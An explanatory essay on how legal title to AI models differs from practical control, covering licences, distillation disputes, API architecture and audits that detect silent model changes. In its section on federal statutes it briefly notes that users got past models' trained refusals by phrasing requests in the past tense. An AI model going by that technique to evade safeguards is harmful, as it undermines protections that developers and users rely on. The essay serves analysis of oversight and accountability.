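# Ownership and control of AI systems: why holding legal title to a model does not secure oversight or accountability

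## What it means to own a model and what it means to control one

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Owning a model means holding title to it, a legally recognised claim through copyright, trade secret, contract or possession of the files. Effective control is the practical ability to make the model behave, or stop behaving, in a given way. A car's owner usually controls it too, because they have the keys, but ownership and control of an AI model are often separate. The organisation that trained the model, the business that offers it to customers, the firm that runs the computers and the person typing the question may be four different parties, and each can affect what the model does in ways the others cannot.

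### The parts of a deployed system

An insurance company might offer its customers a chat assistant for claims. The assistant runs on a model whose weights, the numbers fixed by training, determine how it responds. The weights are stored in a very large file. To answer a customer, a computer converts the message into numbers, combines these with the weights in a long series of arithmetic steps to get a probability for each possible next fragment of text, picks one, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The file has no line about flood damage, for example, that an engineer could delete. Changing how the weights respond requires further training, called fine-tuning. The organisation that did the original training is the developer, and it normally claims title.

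The insurer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the model in its own work or product. It may never train a model itself. It usually directs the model through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. These might tell the model to answer only questions about claims and to pass complaints to a member of staff. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) describes how such instructions form a "prompt stack". The developer's baseline rules, such as bans on certain content, rank highest, and nobody further down can override them. The deployer's instructions rank next, and the user's own preferences, such as a request for shorter answers, rank last. The parties cannot fully see one another's instructions, so a customer who meets an odd refusal may be unable to tell whether the insurer or the developer caused it.

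Instructions of this sort are only text, and they work to the extent that training has made the model likely to follow them. Filters are separate programs that check incoming messages and outgoing answers and block some of them. Tools let the model's output trigger actions in other systems, such as looking up a policy or paying a claim. Any assistant can give a customer wrong information, but one with a payment tool can also send money to the wrong account. The decision to connect a tool may therefore matter more than anything in the system prompt.

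Many developers keep their models' weights on their own computers or a cloud company's and offer API access, which lets customers send requests and receive answers. Others publish the weights. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) contrasts companies that offer models only through restricted APIs or exclusive partnerships with groups such as EleutherAI and BigScience, whose models GPT-J and BLOOM are publicly available under permissive licences. Restricted access tends to lock customers in to one supplier, while open models may leave them without long-term support.

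The user completes the system by choosing what to ask and what to do with the answer. Knowledge is spread along this chain as unevenly as power. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), developers know the limitations and failure modes of their models but not how people will use them, while users know their own purposes but may not know the failure modes. No single entity controls the whole chain. This fairly describes the insurer's assistant, but it fits less well where a developer runs its own chat product on its own machines and sells it directly to the public, because one company then fills every role except the user's.

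### Ownership as a bundle of rights

On one view, ownership is also a bundle of rights that varies from case to case, rather than a single right. The usual reference for this view is the essay "Ownership" (1961) by Antony Honoré, an Oxford professor of civil law whom Hodgson (2012), in *Editorial introduction to ‘Ownership’ by A. M. Honoré (1961)*, describes as internationally known for his work on the subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) gives the standard contents of the bundle for tangible things: a liberty to use the thing, a right to exclusive possession (which puts everyone else under a duty to keep off), a power to license others to do what would otherwise be trespass, and a power to transfer the whole title.

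If the law recognises title to model weights, which is contested, the owner may run the model, forbid others to copy it, license customers to use it, and sell it. The owner can also give up some of these rights and keep the rest. A developer that stores its weights with a cloud company gives up physical possession of the files but keeps the right to decide who may use them. A developer that licenses a customer to run a copy shares the right to use the model and keeps the right to sell it.

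An owner can hold these rights without being able to enforce them herself. The encyclopedia gives the example of a woman who owns a steel factory and decides to close it. If her employees occupy the building to keep it running, she can call the police to evict them. Her right is effective because the state will enforce it on the spot, against people the police can find. The owner of a model can also call on courts and officials, but a court order takes time and has to reach whoever holds the copy.

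Weights also differ from factories in that several parties can control copies of them at once. Only one group can occupy a factory, so an owner who gets it back has ended the occupation. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one person's use of an intellectual product does not preclude anyone else's. If a second party obtains the weights, both copies work, and the owner has lost nothing that it could physically recover.

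Some critics of the bundle view hold that property is a substantial relation between a person and a thing, and that dividing it into separate rights obscures why it matters to a free society. Most theorists who accept the bundle view regard the right to exclude as its core, while others put more weight on the owner's power to set the agenda for how the thing is used. An owner who publishes a model's weights gives up a great deal if exclusion is the core, and perhaps somewhat less if agenda-setting is. On any of these accounts, an owner can have a right without being able to act on it.

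### Owners who do not decide

Large companies were the classic case of that gap long before AI. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means argued that managers controlled the biggest American companies even though shareholders owned them. Means (1931) had worked out the concepts a year earlier in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, defining ownership as having interests in an enterprise and control as having powers over it. For example, a child who inherits a business has every interest in it but almost no power over it. The power belongs to the child's guardian, who has few of the interests.

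Managers of large companies kept control through the shareholder vote. At the end of 1929, the Pennsylvania Railroad's largest shareholder held about a third of one per cent of its stock, and the twenty largest held 2.7 per cent combined. A small shareholder could either not vote or sign the vote over to a committee the managers had picked, so the managers in effect chose their own successors. Means classed 44 per cent of the 200 largest companies, with 58 per cent of their combined wealth, as under management control.

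The evidence for those figures was weaker than it looked. *The Rise and Fall (?) of the Berle–Means Corporation*, by Cheffins, notes that only 88 of the 200 companies fell into that category, and that Berle and Means had direct evidence for just 21 of them. A federal inquiry with legal powers to gather data reported in 1940 that only 61 of the top 200 lacked a centre of ownership control. Berle and Means wrote of a "revolution" in property, though they acknowledged that the separation was not yet complete. According to Cheffins, the separation became the norm after the Second World War and broadly persists, because the large investment institutions that now hold most of the shares are mostly passive.

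Shareholders did keep a legal way to regain control. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr., with 14.5 per cent of the voting stock of Standard Oil of Indiana, removed its chairman after an expensive campaign for other shareholders' votes. An owner with money and prestige could enforce his rights through a procedure that bound the other side. Ownership of a model usually involves a further layer, because shareholders own shares in the company, the company holds title to the model, and people inside and outside the company operate it. Shareholders therefore have to act through several other people to change what the model does.

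Berle and Means attributed owners' loss of control to the scattering of votes among many shareholders. But even a single owner with undisputed rights can lose control through lack of knowledge. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) called the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority", and built a small mathematical model of how those with formal authority lose real authority.

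In their model a superior and a subordinate have to choose one project out of several, or none. At the outset the projects all look alike, and at least one of them is bad enough that nobody would want to pick blindly. Both parties investigate. The superior learns what every project would yield with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. The superior may always overrule. If she has learned the facts, she picks the project she likes best. If she has not and the subordinate has, he proposes the project *he* likes best, and she approves it, because on average his proposal is worth something to her and a blind choice is worse than nothing. If neither knows, nothing happens. The subordinate therefore decides in effect with probability

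(1 − *E*) × *e*.

If *E* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.9, the superior makes the choice herself in 20 per cent of cases. Nothing happens in 8 per cent (0.8 × 0.1), and the subordinate's proposal goes through in the remaining 72 per cent (0.8 × 0.9), even though the superior keeps the right to overrule it.

She loses little when real authority passes to a subordinate who shares her aims, and more the further their aims diverge. Aghion and Tirole write *B* for the superior's gain from her own favourite project and α for the fraction of *B* she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. Leaving aside the burden of her own investigation, her expected gain is *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*. With the numbers above, this is 0.92*B* if their aims coincide fully (α = 1) and 0.56*B* if α is one half.

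In the same equations, the superior's benefit from a little more investigation is proportional to 1 − α*e*, so she gains less from checking a subordinate who more often knows the facts. If α is 0.9, that factor is 0.73 for a subordinate who knows the facts 30 per cent of the time and 0.19 for one who knows them 90 per cent of the time. Overload and urgency also reduce checking, because a superior with many subordinates has less attention for each, and one who must decide quickly is more likely to approve what is in front of her.

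In the case of AI, the superior might be a company with title to a model or a manager with the right to approve its use. The subordinate might be a deployer, a contractor, or the AI system itself where it proposes actions for a person to confirm. The arithmetic applies even if the system has no interests of its own, as long as its proposals sometimes differ from what the person would have chosen. Being "informed" means knowing what each option would lead to in the decision at hand. To decide whether the insurer's assistant should pay a particular claim, the person approving it needs to see the request, the proposed answer and the records behind it, and needs the time and skill to judge them. To decide whether to put a new version of the model into service, the person needs test results from the kind of work the model will meet. Having the weights does not provide what either decision requires.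 Developers tend to know how the model fails and users tend to know the circumstances of use, so each may have a low *E* on a question that depends on both.

Aghion and Tirole note a limit to their result. If some projects would seriously harm the superior, and the subordinate can prove what he knows, then even an uninformed superior can withhold approval until he shows her that his proposal is not one of the harmful ones. A deployer that refuses to launch until it has seen the developer's test results is using formal authority in this way, so formal authority can still matter when its holder starts out uninformed.

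The other limit is more serious for AI. The formula assumes that the superior can always reverse the subordinate's choice, but the owner of an AI model may know exactly what is going wrong on someone else's computers and be unable to intervene. Since she can't act on what she knows, *E* is effectively zero, and the subordinate's share rises from 0.72 to 0.9.

### The five means of control

Effective control of a model consists of five practical abilities: to train it, configure it, run or stop it, observe it, and admit or exclude users. Someone can own a model and still lack one or more of them.

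Training a model means changing its weights, either initially or by fine-tuning. Training can shift how the model responds across every use at once, but it cannot guarantee a particular response in a particular situation, and it does not change copies that other people already hold.

Configuring a model means setting the system prompt, filters, tools and permissions around it without changing its weights. A deployer can use these settings to narrow what its product does within minutes, but the limits apply only to that product. Anyone who runs the same weights without these settings gets a model without those limits.

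Being able to run or stop a model means controlling the computers it runs on. Whoever controls them can shut the model down on those machines, but doing so does not improve its answers, reverse a payment that has already gone out, or stop a copy running elsewhere.

Observing means seeing what goes into the model, what comes out and what its tools do, either as it happens or in logs. This raises *E*. Observing changes nothing by itself, and it covers only the traffic that passes the observer.

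Controlling a model includes deciding who may use it, which in practice means issuing and revoking accounts and keys. This can keep out a user known to be dangerous, but it does not govern what admitted users do with the model's answers, and it fails against people who hide their identity or have their own copy of the model.

Legal title is not one of the five means of control. It may help its holder obtain them through a contract or a court, and a developer that has never let the weights leave its own machines starts out with most of them. But a different party can hold each one. In the insurer's case, the developer trains the model, the insurer configures its own product, and a cloud company may be the one able to shut the model down.

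Control is therefore a matter of degree, and several parties usually hold some of it. Means found the same problem in companies, where everyone "from president to office boy" has some control over something, so he proposed using the word only for the major powers. He used "joint control" to describe two or more parties holding important powers and each having to take the others into account, and he suspected that it was more common in big companies than the statistics showed. Joint control is probably normal for AI systems built from several firms' parts.

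### Control, oversight and accountability

Discussions of AI often conflate control with oversight and accountability. Control is a capacity that its holder may leave unused. Oversight is an activity, which requires someone to be watching the system and able to correct or stop it in time. Accountability means having to explain to someone else what the system did and bear the consequences.

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, follows earlier writers in using the word "forum" for whoever holds a party to account, such as a regulator, a manager or an electorate. A party is accountable if the forum can request information about its actions, discuss that information with it, and impose a sanction. Kun holds that without a sanction there is no accountability. Kun's historical example is Magna Carta, the charter of 1215 that empowered twenty-five barons to enforce its terms against the king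 of England. Any four of them could bring a grievance to the king and claim redress, backed by armed force. The barons could make the king answer for his rule without governing the country themselves.

A party can have control, oversight or accountability without the other two. Suppose someone downloads a model, sets it to post messages on a website under a false name, keeps no logs and leaves it running unattended. That person has control, because they can retrain, reconfigure or switch off the system at will, but nobody is watching it, and no forum knows whom to question.

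Oversight is harder to isolate because it includes the ability to stop the system, which is always a form of control. That control can be slight. For example, an outside reviewer might read the replies of the insurer's assistant before they are sent and phone an engineer at the insurer, who must hold back any reply the reviewer objects to. The reviewer has no password and cannot change a setting, choose the model or decide who uses it. If the contract makes the insurer solely responsible for bad replies, the reviewer is not accountable for them either.

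A person can be held accountable for a model's decisions without controlling the model. For example, a bank branch manager might have to explain refused loans to a regulator and lose a bonus when the explanations fall short. Head office runs the model that scores the applications. The manager sees only whether each application was approved, after the decision is made, and cannot change the decision or the model.

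Holding the manager responsible is unfair and unlikely to improve the system. Kun argues that accountability is forward-looking, and that sanctions should steer the responsible party towards better conduct and lead to changes in the AI. That can happen only if the sanctioned party can train or configure the model, or has leverage over someone who can. However often the regulator fines the branch manager, the model at head office will go on scoring applications as before.

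## What can be owned in a model, and what a licence can enforce

A developer that claims to own a model may be relying on copyright, trade secrecy, contract, the European Union's database right or possession of the files. These protect different things against different people, and a developer can lose one while keeping another.

### Five grounds for a claim of title

Copyright may not cover model weights at all. If it does, it would be the most useful form of protection for a developer that wants to publish its weights, because it still applies after publication. It lets the author of an original work stop anyone from copying it, including people who never agreed to any terms, and it lasts for decades.

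Trade secrecy protects information that is valuable because others do not have it, if its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer that keeps its weights on guarded machines probably meets both conditions, and could sue an employee who took the weights to a rival. It could not sue someone who arrived at the same result independently or by reverse engineering (studying a product to work out how it was made). Publishing the weights permanently ends their protection as a secret. Attorneys cited in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say that AI companies are turning to such suits against competitors and former employees, partly because other legal protection is weak.

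A contract can protect whatever the parties agree on, even information that nobody owns, but it binds only those parties. Its duties usually end when the agreement does, and they don't apply to a third party who gets the material from a customer.

The database right exists in the EU but not in the United States. Since 1996 it has let the maker of a database stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of the contents for fifteen years, even after publication. The maker must have a base in the EU and must have invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents. A European developer might claim the right in a training dataset, but the right fits weights badly. The law defines a database as a collection of independent items that people can access individually, and a single weight means nothing without the others. The EU's Court of Justice also held in 2004,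 in a case about horse-racing data, that money spent collecting existing data counts towards the required investment but money spent creating data does not. Training creates the weights, so its cost would probably not count.

A developer with the only copy of a model's weights can control access to them whether or not the law treats the weights as property. It can refuse to hand them over, and laws against theft and computer break-ins protect its machines from intruders. This protection works against everyone, but only until someone else has a copy.

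### Why copyright may not reach the weights

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) argues that, under American law, developers probably do not own what they license. Henderson is a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley is a law professor at Stanford.

American copyright in a model's outputs requires a human author. In 2023 the US Copyright Office compared a person who prompts a model to a client who instructs a commissioned artist. The user describes what they want, but the model determines how it is expressed. If even the user is not the author, the developer has a weaker claim, and developers seem to accept this. OpenAI and Anthropic both assign to their users whatever rights, "if any", they have in the outputs.

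Henderson and Lemley apply the same reasoning to weights. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets each of the billions of numbers. The US Copyright Act also excludes any procedure, process, system or method of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. A developer claiming copyright in weights would have to overcome both objections.

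A developer might claim copyright in its selection of training data and treat the model as a version of that collection. But most of the data belongs to other people, automated filters do much of the selecting, and the finished model rarely resembles any particular item in the collection. Developers also have a strong reason not to argue that a model contains its training data, because the authors and publishers now suing them argue the same thing. A copyright claim over the software that runs a model is safer, but it gives little control, since anyone with the weights can run them with different software.

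The best argument for copyright in model weights rests on the human choices made in training. A camera also forms its image automatically, yet in 1884 the US Supreme Court upheld copyright in a photograph of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had posed him and arranged the scene. Developers make comparable choices when they decide what a model should read and which answers to reward, and researchers have deliberately trained models towards particular political viewpoints. Henderson and Lemley answer that these choices control a model's tendencies, and are at least as remote from the final weights as a prompt is from a generated picture. That seems the more natural reading of the Copyright Office's position, though a court could decide otherwise. Even then, the photograph comparison would not overcome copyright's exclusion of methods and processes, because a portrait, unlike a model, performs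 no function.

A developer could answer that objection by pointing to ordinary software. Courts treat copying a program's object code, the ones and zeros a machine executes, as infringement, although the code is functional and hardly anyone can read it. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a mechanical translation of code that a programmer wrote, and that weights have no such original.

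### Whether a contract can take copyright's place

Without copyright, a developer must rely on its terms of use. American courts generally enforce terms that a user has clicked to accept, but often refuse to enforce terms that are only linked on the site. Most large developers now meet the courts' standard on their own pages.

Even a properly formed contract can be unenforceable in the United States, because contract law is state law and federal law overrides state law where the two conflict (preemption). The Copyright Act expressly overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Most courts apply this even to material that copyright doesn't protect, such as the facts in a book, because otherwise a company could use a contract to restrict what Congress left free for everyone.

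Courts disagree about when a contract creates a right equivalent to copyright. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence that barred commercial use of a database with no copyright in its contents. It reasoned that a contract binds only its parties, whereas copyright binds everyone. The federal appeals court in New York took a stricter view in 2022, after Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, sued Google for allegedly displaying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that its contract claim was really a claim to control copying, which belongs to copyright law. Henderson and Lemley think a developer is in almost exactly Genius's position when it forbids customers to train other models on outputs the developer does not own.

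A third case went further. In 2024 William Alsup, a federal trial judge in California, rejected the social media company X's claims against Bright Data, a firm that had collected public posts from X's site and sold them. He reasoned that the claims would let X "entrench its own private copyright system". X had only a licence to its users' posts, yet its terms would have removed the public's right of fair use, which allows some copying without a licence. Alsup stressed that the case concerned standard terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people, not contracts negotiated between sophisticated parties. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon about the use of its model Claude is much closer to a negotiated contract. The decision does not bind other courts, and X was later allowed to proceed with an amended claim that the scraping had made its servers fail.

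If other judges follow Alsup, terms that forbid competition are the least likely to be enforced, because they restrict copying and reuse directly. Terms against harmful use are more likely to be enforced. A ban on impersonating real people, for example, concerns privacy and deception more than copying, and Henderson and Lemley accept that a court might enforce a narrow term of this kind against a user who agreed to it.

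Henderson and Lemley argue that copyright law displaces contracts about model weights, but a developer could answer with a 2004 decision by a federal appeals court in Atlanta. The court held that copyright law did not displace a claim over stolen ideas, because ideas fall outside the subject matter of copyright. The developer could say the same of weights, and the more purely functional they are, the weaker the case for displacement. Henderson and Lemley call the decision an outlier that contradicts the statute and earlier rulings. But when they wrote, no court had directly decided whether machine-made works fall within the area where copyright displaces state law, so the second half of their argument is less secure than the first.

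Companies still rely on ordinary contract law to enforce licences. The law firm Proskauer (2025) describes a suit in which Fastcase, which licenses a database of case law, alleges that the legal research company Alexi breached its licence by using the data to train and run a commercial AI product. Alexi reportedly denied any breach. The dispute concerns data rather than a model, but contract is strongest in cases like this, where two businesses have a specific licence with a stated purpose.

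Two US federal statutes probably do little to help a developer enforce restrictions on a model's use. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works. A model's trained refusals are a poor lock, since users have got past them by putting a request in the past tense, and in 2024 the Copyright Office took the position that bypassing them does not violate this rule. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main anti-hacking law, prohibits entering a computer without authority or going beyond the access one has. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person does not violate the Act merely by using permitted access for a forbidden purpose. A customer who logs in normally and asks for something the terms prohibit is therefore probably not violating it, and neither is a person who retrains a model that the developer has given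 away.

### How use restrictions work

Developers write two broad kinds of restriction, some commercial and others meant to prevent harm. Among the commercial ones, the licence for Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 barred people from using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model. Meta dropped that rule in Llama 3.1 and instead required anyone who built a new model from it to start the new model's name with "Llama". To prevent harm, the OpenRAIL family of "responsible AI" licences attaches a list of banned uses to models that are otherwise free to download. One such licence, for the image generator Stable Diffusion, prohibits using the model to give medical advice. Most large developers have similar lists, covering such things as harassment, impersonation and election interference.

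The consequences of breaching a copyright licence depend on whether the broken term is a condition or a covenant. If it is a condition, the user has permission to copy only while complying with it, so the owner can sue a user who breaks it for copyright infringement. A covenant is only a promise, so the owner can sue only for breach of contract and normally has to prove its losses. Open-source software licences rely on conditions, and in 2008 a US appeals court confirmed that the author of free software could enforce them through copyright.

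If weights have no copyright, the developer cannot enforce a licence under copyright law by withdrawing permission to copy, because the user never needed that permission. Meta's Llama licences let Meta terminate the agreement after a breach and require the user to delete the model, but that requirement is a contractual promise that binds only the person who accepted the licence. People routinely upload open models again with the terms altered or missing. Meta would also probably struggle to prove damages if a stranger used a free model to harass somebody else.

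Legislation can give licence terms the legal force they lack on their own. California's AI Transparency Act requires certain developers to build hidden markers into AI-generated content and to make their licensees keep that function working. If a developer learns that a licensee has disabled the function, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the statute then requires the licensee to stop using the system. That duty doesn't depend on who owns the weights, but someone still has to find the licensee and enforce it. Henderson and Lemley expect little compliance where only the licence backs such a rule, and would prefer that legislatures ban harmful uses directly.

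### Enforcement so far

When Henderson and Lemley surveyed the field in early 2025, they knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its use restrictions, even where the breaches were obvious. Developers closed accounts instead. In January 2024, OpenAI banned the developer of a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, then a candidate for US president. OpenAI can do this without a court because it controls access to the machines that run the model, but it has to notice the breach first.

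Meta struggled to stop unauthorised copying of the original Llama. In 2023 it sent copyright notices to websites hosting copies, but eventually gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients began to dispute the notices. People have also used open image generators to make sexual images of others without consent, which nearly all the licences prohibit. The San Francisco City Attorney, rather than a developer, sued the operators of websites offering to make such images, relying on California's law against unlawful business practices.

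Henderson and Lemley suggest that developers are reluctant to enforce their terms in court because they have more to lose than to gain. Developers collected much of their training data from websites whose terms may have forbidden it. A ruling that upheld such terms would strengthen the case against the developer that won it, while a ruling against them would show everyone that the developer's own terms were unenforceable. Cost is a poor explanation for the reluctance, since some developers are among the richest companies in the world.

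Unenforced terms still influence people who take them seriously. A company with a legal department may comply to avoid a lawsuit it would probably win. Researchers may abandon safety tests that involve deliberately getting around a model's safety measures. The terms for Llama 3.2, for example, prohibit this and make no exception for good-faith research. Someone running a fraud doesn't worry about breaching a licence, so the terms may restrain careful people more than dangerous ones.

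### The disputes over distillation

The most valuable of these restrictions is probably the ban on distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. A company sends many questions to an established model, records the answers, and trains its own "student" model to produce similar ones. In 2023 researchers at Stanford made a small model called Alpaca this way, by training Llama on answers from an OpenAI model. Developers also distil their own models to get smaller versions that are cheaper to run.

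The law firm Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* points out that a rival can distil a model with only API access, training its own model on the answers without ever obtaining the weights. This makes a trade secret claim difficult, because the developer sent out those answers itself and the law permits reverse engineering. It is unsettled whether distillation counts as reverse engineering and, if it does, whether standard terms can forbid it.

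The accusations have grown more detailed over time. In early 2025 OpenAI claimed to have evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI considered a breach of its terms of use (ITPro, *DeepSeek accused of training its models on OpenAI’s content*). In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of the same practice. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Fortune, 2026). That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which may help explain why closing accounts was not a quick remedy.

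*License to Distill*, published by the investment firm Variant, reads Anthropic's charge as saying, in effect, that distilling its models is illegal. Gizmodo, reporting on a later accusation against Chinese competitors, notes that Anthropic alleged nothing definitively illegal in either case, only a breach of its terms that called for a joint response from American companies and government. Gizmodo's reading fits the law better. If Henderson and Lemley are right, the ban on training competing models is the term courts are least likely to enforce. The fake accounts might give Anthropic a stronger claim than the distillation, since lying to get past a login is closer to conduct that courts already punish.

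It is unclear whether any developer has yet sued a rival for distillation. A judgment against a company in China would be difficult to enforce, and a third party that found the model's answers in a public dataset would not have broken any agreement.

### Control over what models learn

In *Shadow Derivatives*, McCabe (2026) argues that contracts have given developers, despite their limited ownership rights, exclusive control over the most valuable thing in the business, which is what their models learn from use. McCabe, a lawyer who spent twenty years negotiating technology contracts at IBM, Accenture and Genpact, agrees that copyright does not cover weights. He regards this as a deliberate choice by lawmakers to keep useful methods free for others to build on.

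His main example is a bank that pays for a fraud detection system. The developer fine-tunes the model on the bank's transactions and its staff's corrections, which makes the model better at spotting fraud. Under the contract, the bank has bought access to a service, not a model. It owns the outputs, which the contract defines narrowly as the results the system returns. The developer owns any improvement to the service, regardless of whose data produced it, and everything the contract doesn't mention. The bank also cannot use the results to train a replacement. If it leaves, it has to start from nothing, while the developer can sell the improved model to the bank's competitors.

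McCabe does not think this arrangement depends on trade secrecy. Secrecy has limits, such as the freedom to reverse engineer, and the contract removes them by forbidding the customer to try. He does think it matters that customers cannot see inside the model, because this prevents them from putting a price on what is there. In his experience, even large customers negotiate over price and service levels and hardly ever over this.

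A defender of such contracts could say that a bank has good lawyers, gets a better service in return and can take its business elsewhere. McCabe accepts some of this and does not want courts to strike down all such contracts. He proposes that a judge first ask whether the contract gives one side exclusive control over something that copyright deliberately leaves free. If it does, the judge should ask whether the customer could see what it was giving up and judge its worth, and whether enforcing the term would defeat copyright's purpose in leaving that thing free. Depending on the answers, the court might read the clause narrowly or refuse to enforce it.

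The bank is hypothetical. McCabe says it reflects contracts he has seen, but the essay includes no figures on how common such contracts are. The size of the problem also depends on whether a developer trains on its customers' data.

McCabe mostly describes a different situation from Henderson and Lemley, so they can seem to disagree about whether AI contracts work. A developer that has published its weights, or is pursuing a rival for copying its model's answers, needs a court to make someone else stop. The bank's supplier already has the improved model on its own machines and needs the contract mainly to defeat any claim the bank might make. If a judge threw out every clause McCabe objects to, the bank might be free to train a new model on the old one's answers, but it still would not have the weights.

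## API access: what the customer directs and what the developer keeps

Every customer with API access depends on a model that stays on someone else's machines, as McCabe's bank does.

### The path of a request

Suppose a policyholder tells the insurer's claims assistant that her kitchen has flooded and asks what to send in. The insurer's software adds the system prompt, the conversation so far and a list of tools the model may call. It sends all of this to the developer with a secret key that identifies the insurer's account.

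The developer's servers first check the key. The insurer decides which of its own customers may use the assistant, but the developer decides whether the insurer has an account, how many requests it may send and which models it may use. Who is allowed to use a model can matter as much as which model it is. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public but offers Mythos 5, which lacks some of the safeguards, only to approved partners such as organisations that defend critical software.

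The insurer wrote the system prompt, and the developer can read it because it arrives with every request. The policyholder normally can't see it. A company that hosts the model may also add its own instructions. *API-TAIL*, an audit of hosted models discussed below, excluded ten services because they compressed the weights heavily, added their own system prompt or ignored a setting the customer had chosen.

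The developer's input filters, often AI systems called classifiers, then screen the request for signs of misuse. The developer tunes them, and an ordinary customer can't turn them off. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers, the API usually returns a category such as "cyber" or "bio" and a short explanation when it blocks a request. Anthropic charges for refusals in certain categories to discourage people from probing the safeguards at scale.

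The insurer names the model it wants, but a different one may answer. If a filter blocks the request, the insurer can arrange for another Claude model to try, either one that Anthropic recommends or one of up to three that the insurer picks from a permitted list. Anthropic can change its recommendations and does not publish the routing in its list of models, but the response identifies the model that answered. Later messages in the same conversation may go straight to that model for about an hour.

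The customer can adjust some settings for how the model generates its answer, such as how random its word choice is. Many current models produce intermediate reasoning before the answer, and Anthropic lets customers read a summary of it. Anthropic's filters block prompts that ask for the full reasoning, so the insurer has less information than the developer when an answer looks wrong.

An output filter can stop an answer partway through. Anthropic charges for the part already sent and tells customers to discard it. The insurer can add its own checks before the policyholder sees the answer.

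The insurer has the most control at the point where the model's output takes effect. If the model outputs an instruction to pay a claim, no money moves until the insurer's software carries it out. The insurer can require staff approval for every payment, or disconnect the payment tool, without asking the developer.

Both companies can keep logs. The insurer can record what it sent and received, while the developer sets its own retention rules. For its most capable class of models, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and from other companies' platforms. It says it will use the data only for safety purposes, such as detecting attacks spread across many requests, and won't train new models on it. The policyholder can't see either company's logs, no matter who is legally responsible for the personal data in them.

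The insurer therefore configures its own product, monitors its own traffic and decides who can use the product. The developer keeps the other means of control and can see patterns across customers that no single customer could, which helps it catch misuse. But the insurer depends on a service that the developer can change.

### Detecting changes from outside

Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew attention to this problem in 2023 by comparing versions of ChatGPT on a range of tests. The versions were publicly identified as different, so the comparison could not show whether a model had changed while its name stayed the same. Later researchers have tested for such changes directly.

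Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025) monitored 189 endpoints from ten companies every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is an address at which one company offers one model. Some APIs return both the text of an answer and the probabilities behind each fragment of it. The researchers sent the single letter "x", asked for one fragment in reply, and compared the average probabilities in one set of 24 readings with those in the next. In laboratory trials the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint.

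The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or nearly one per endpoint per year. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 involved open-weight models, whose users might have expected more stability. The method detects shifts in output but can't tell whether they came from a new model or from new hardware or software. When the researchers asked some of the companies what had happened, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply.

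In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) developed a way to detect changes to a model using only the text it returns. Only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts, also returned probabilities. The method looks for short inputs where two words tie as the most likely start of the reply. With randomness set to its minimum, the model still sometimes gives one word and sometimes the other, but even a small change to its weights tends to make it give the same word every time. The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight.

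One of the eight matched a public notice. The hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for an older model from the French developer Mistral to an entirely different one with about twice as many weights. A customer who missed the notice would have kept using the old name and received the new model's answers.

Sometimes the company running the model does not know about a change either. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and at their peak they affected 16 per cent of requests to one model. The same year, altered system prompts reached users of xAI's chatbot Grok three times. xAI blamed two of these incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

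Other changes are deliberate, since a seller can save money by substituting a cheaper model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined unofficial resellers. One charged the official price for GPT-5, but its answers matched those of GLM-4-9B, a low-cost open model. Complete substitutions are now fairly easy to catch. *KBF* (2026) identifies a model by the limits of its knowledge, comparing a suspect service with the official one. Across 16 endpoints, it caught all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 honest comparisons. *AgentProv* (2026) looks at which tools a model chooses in set situations, because an honest host's extra system prompt can change the wording of answers enough to cause false alarms in text-based tests. It distinguished all 630 pairs of model versions tested.

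A host that swaps only some of its answers is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses this by running the advertised model locally and measuring how surprising each returned answer would be if that model had written it. For each fragment *t*, let *s* be its surprise (the negative logarithm of its probability), *H* the average surprise the model would expect at that point, and σ² the variance. The score for the whole answer is

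*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √Σσₜ².

A score near zero means a typical answer, and a score above 3 means a very unusual one. An honest host's settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the test first corrects for any shift across the whole batch and then counts the answers that still score above 3. It flags the host if that count is higher than the genuine model produces under a range of ordinary settings.

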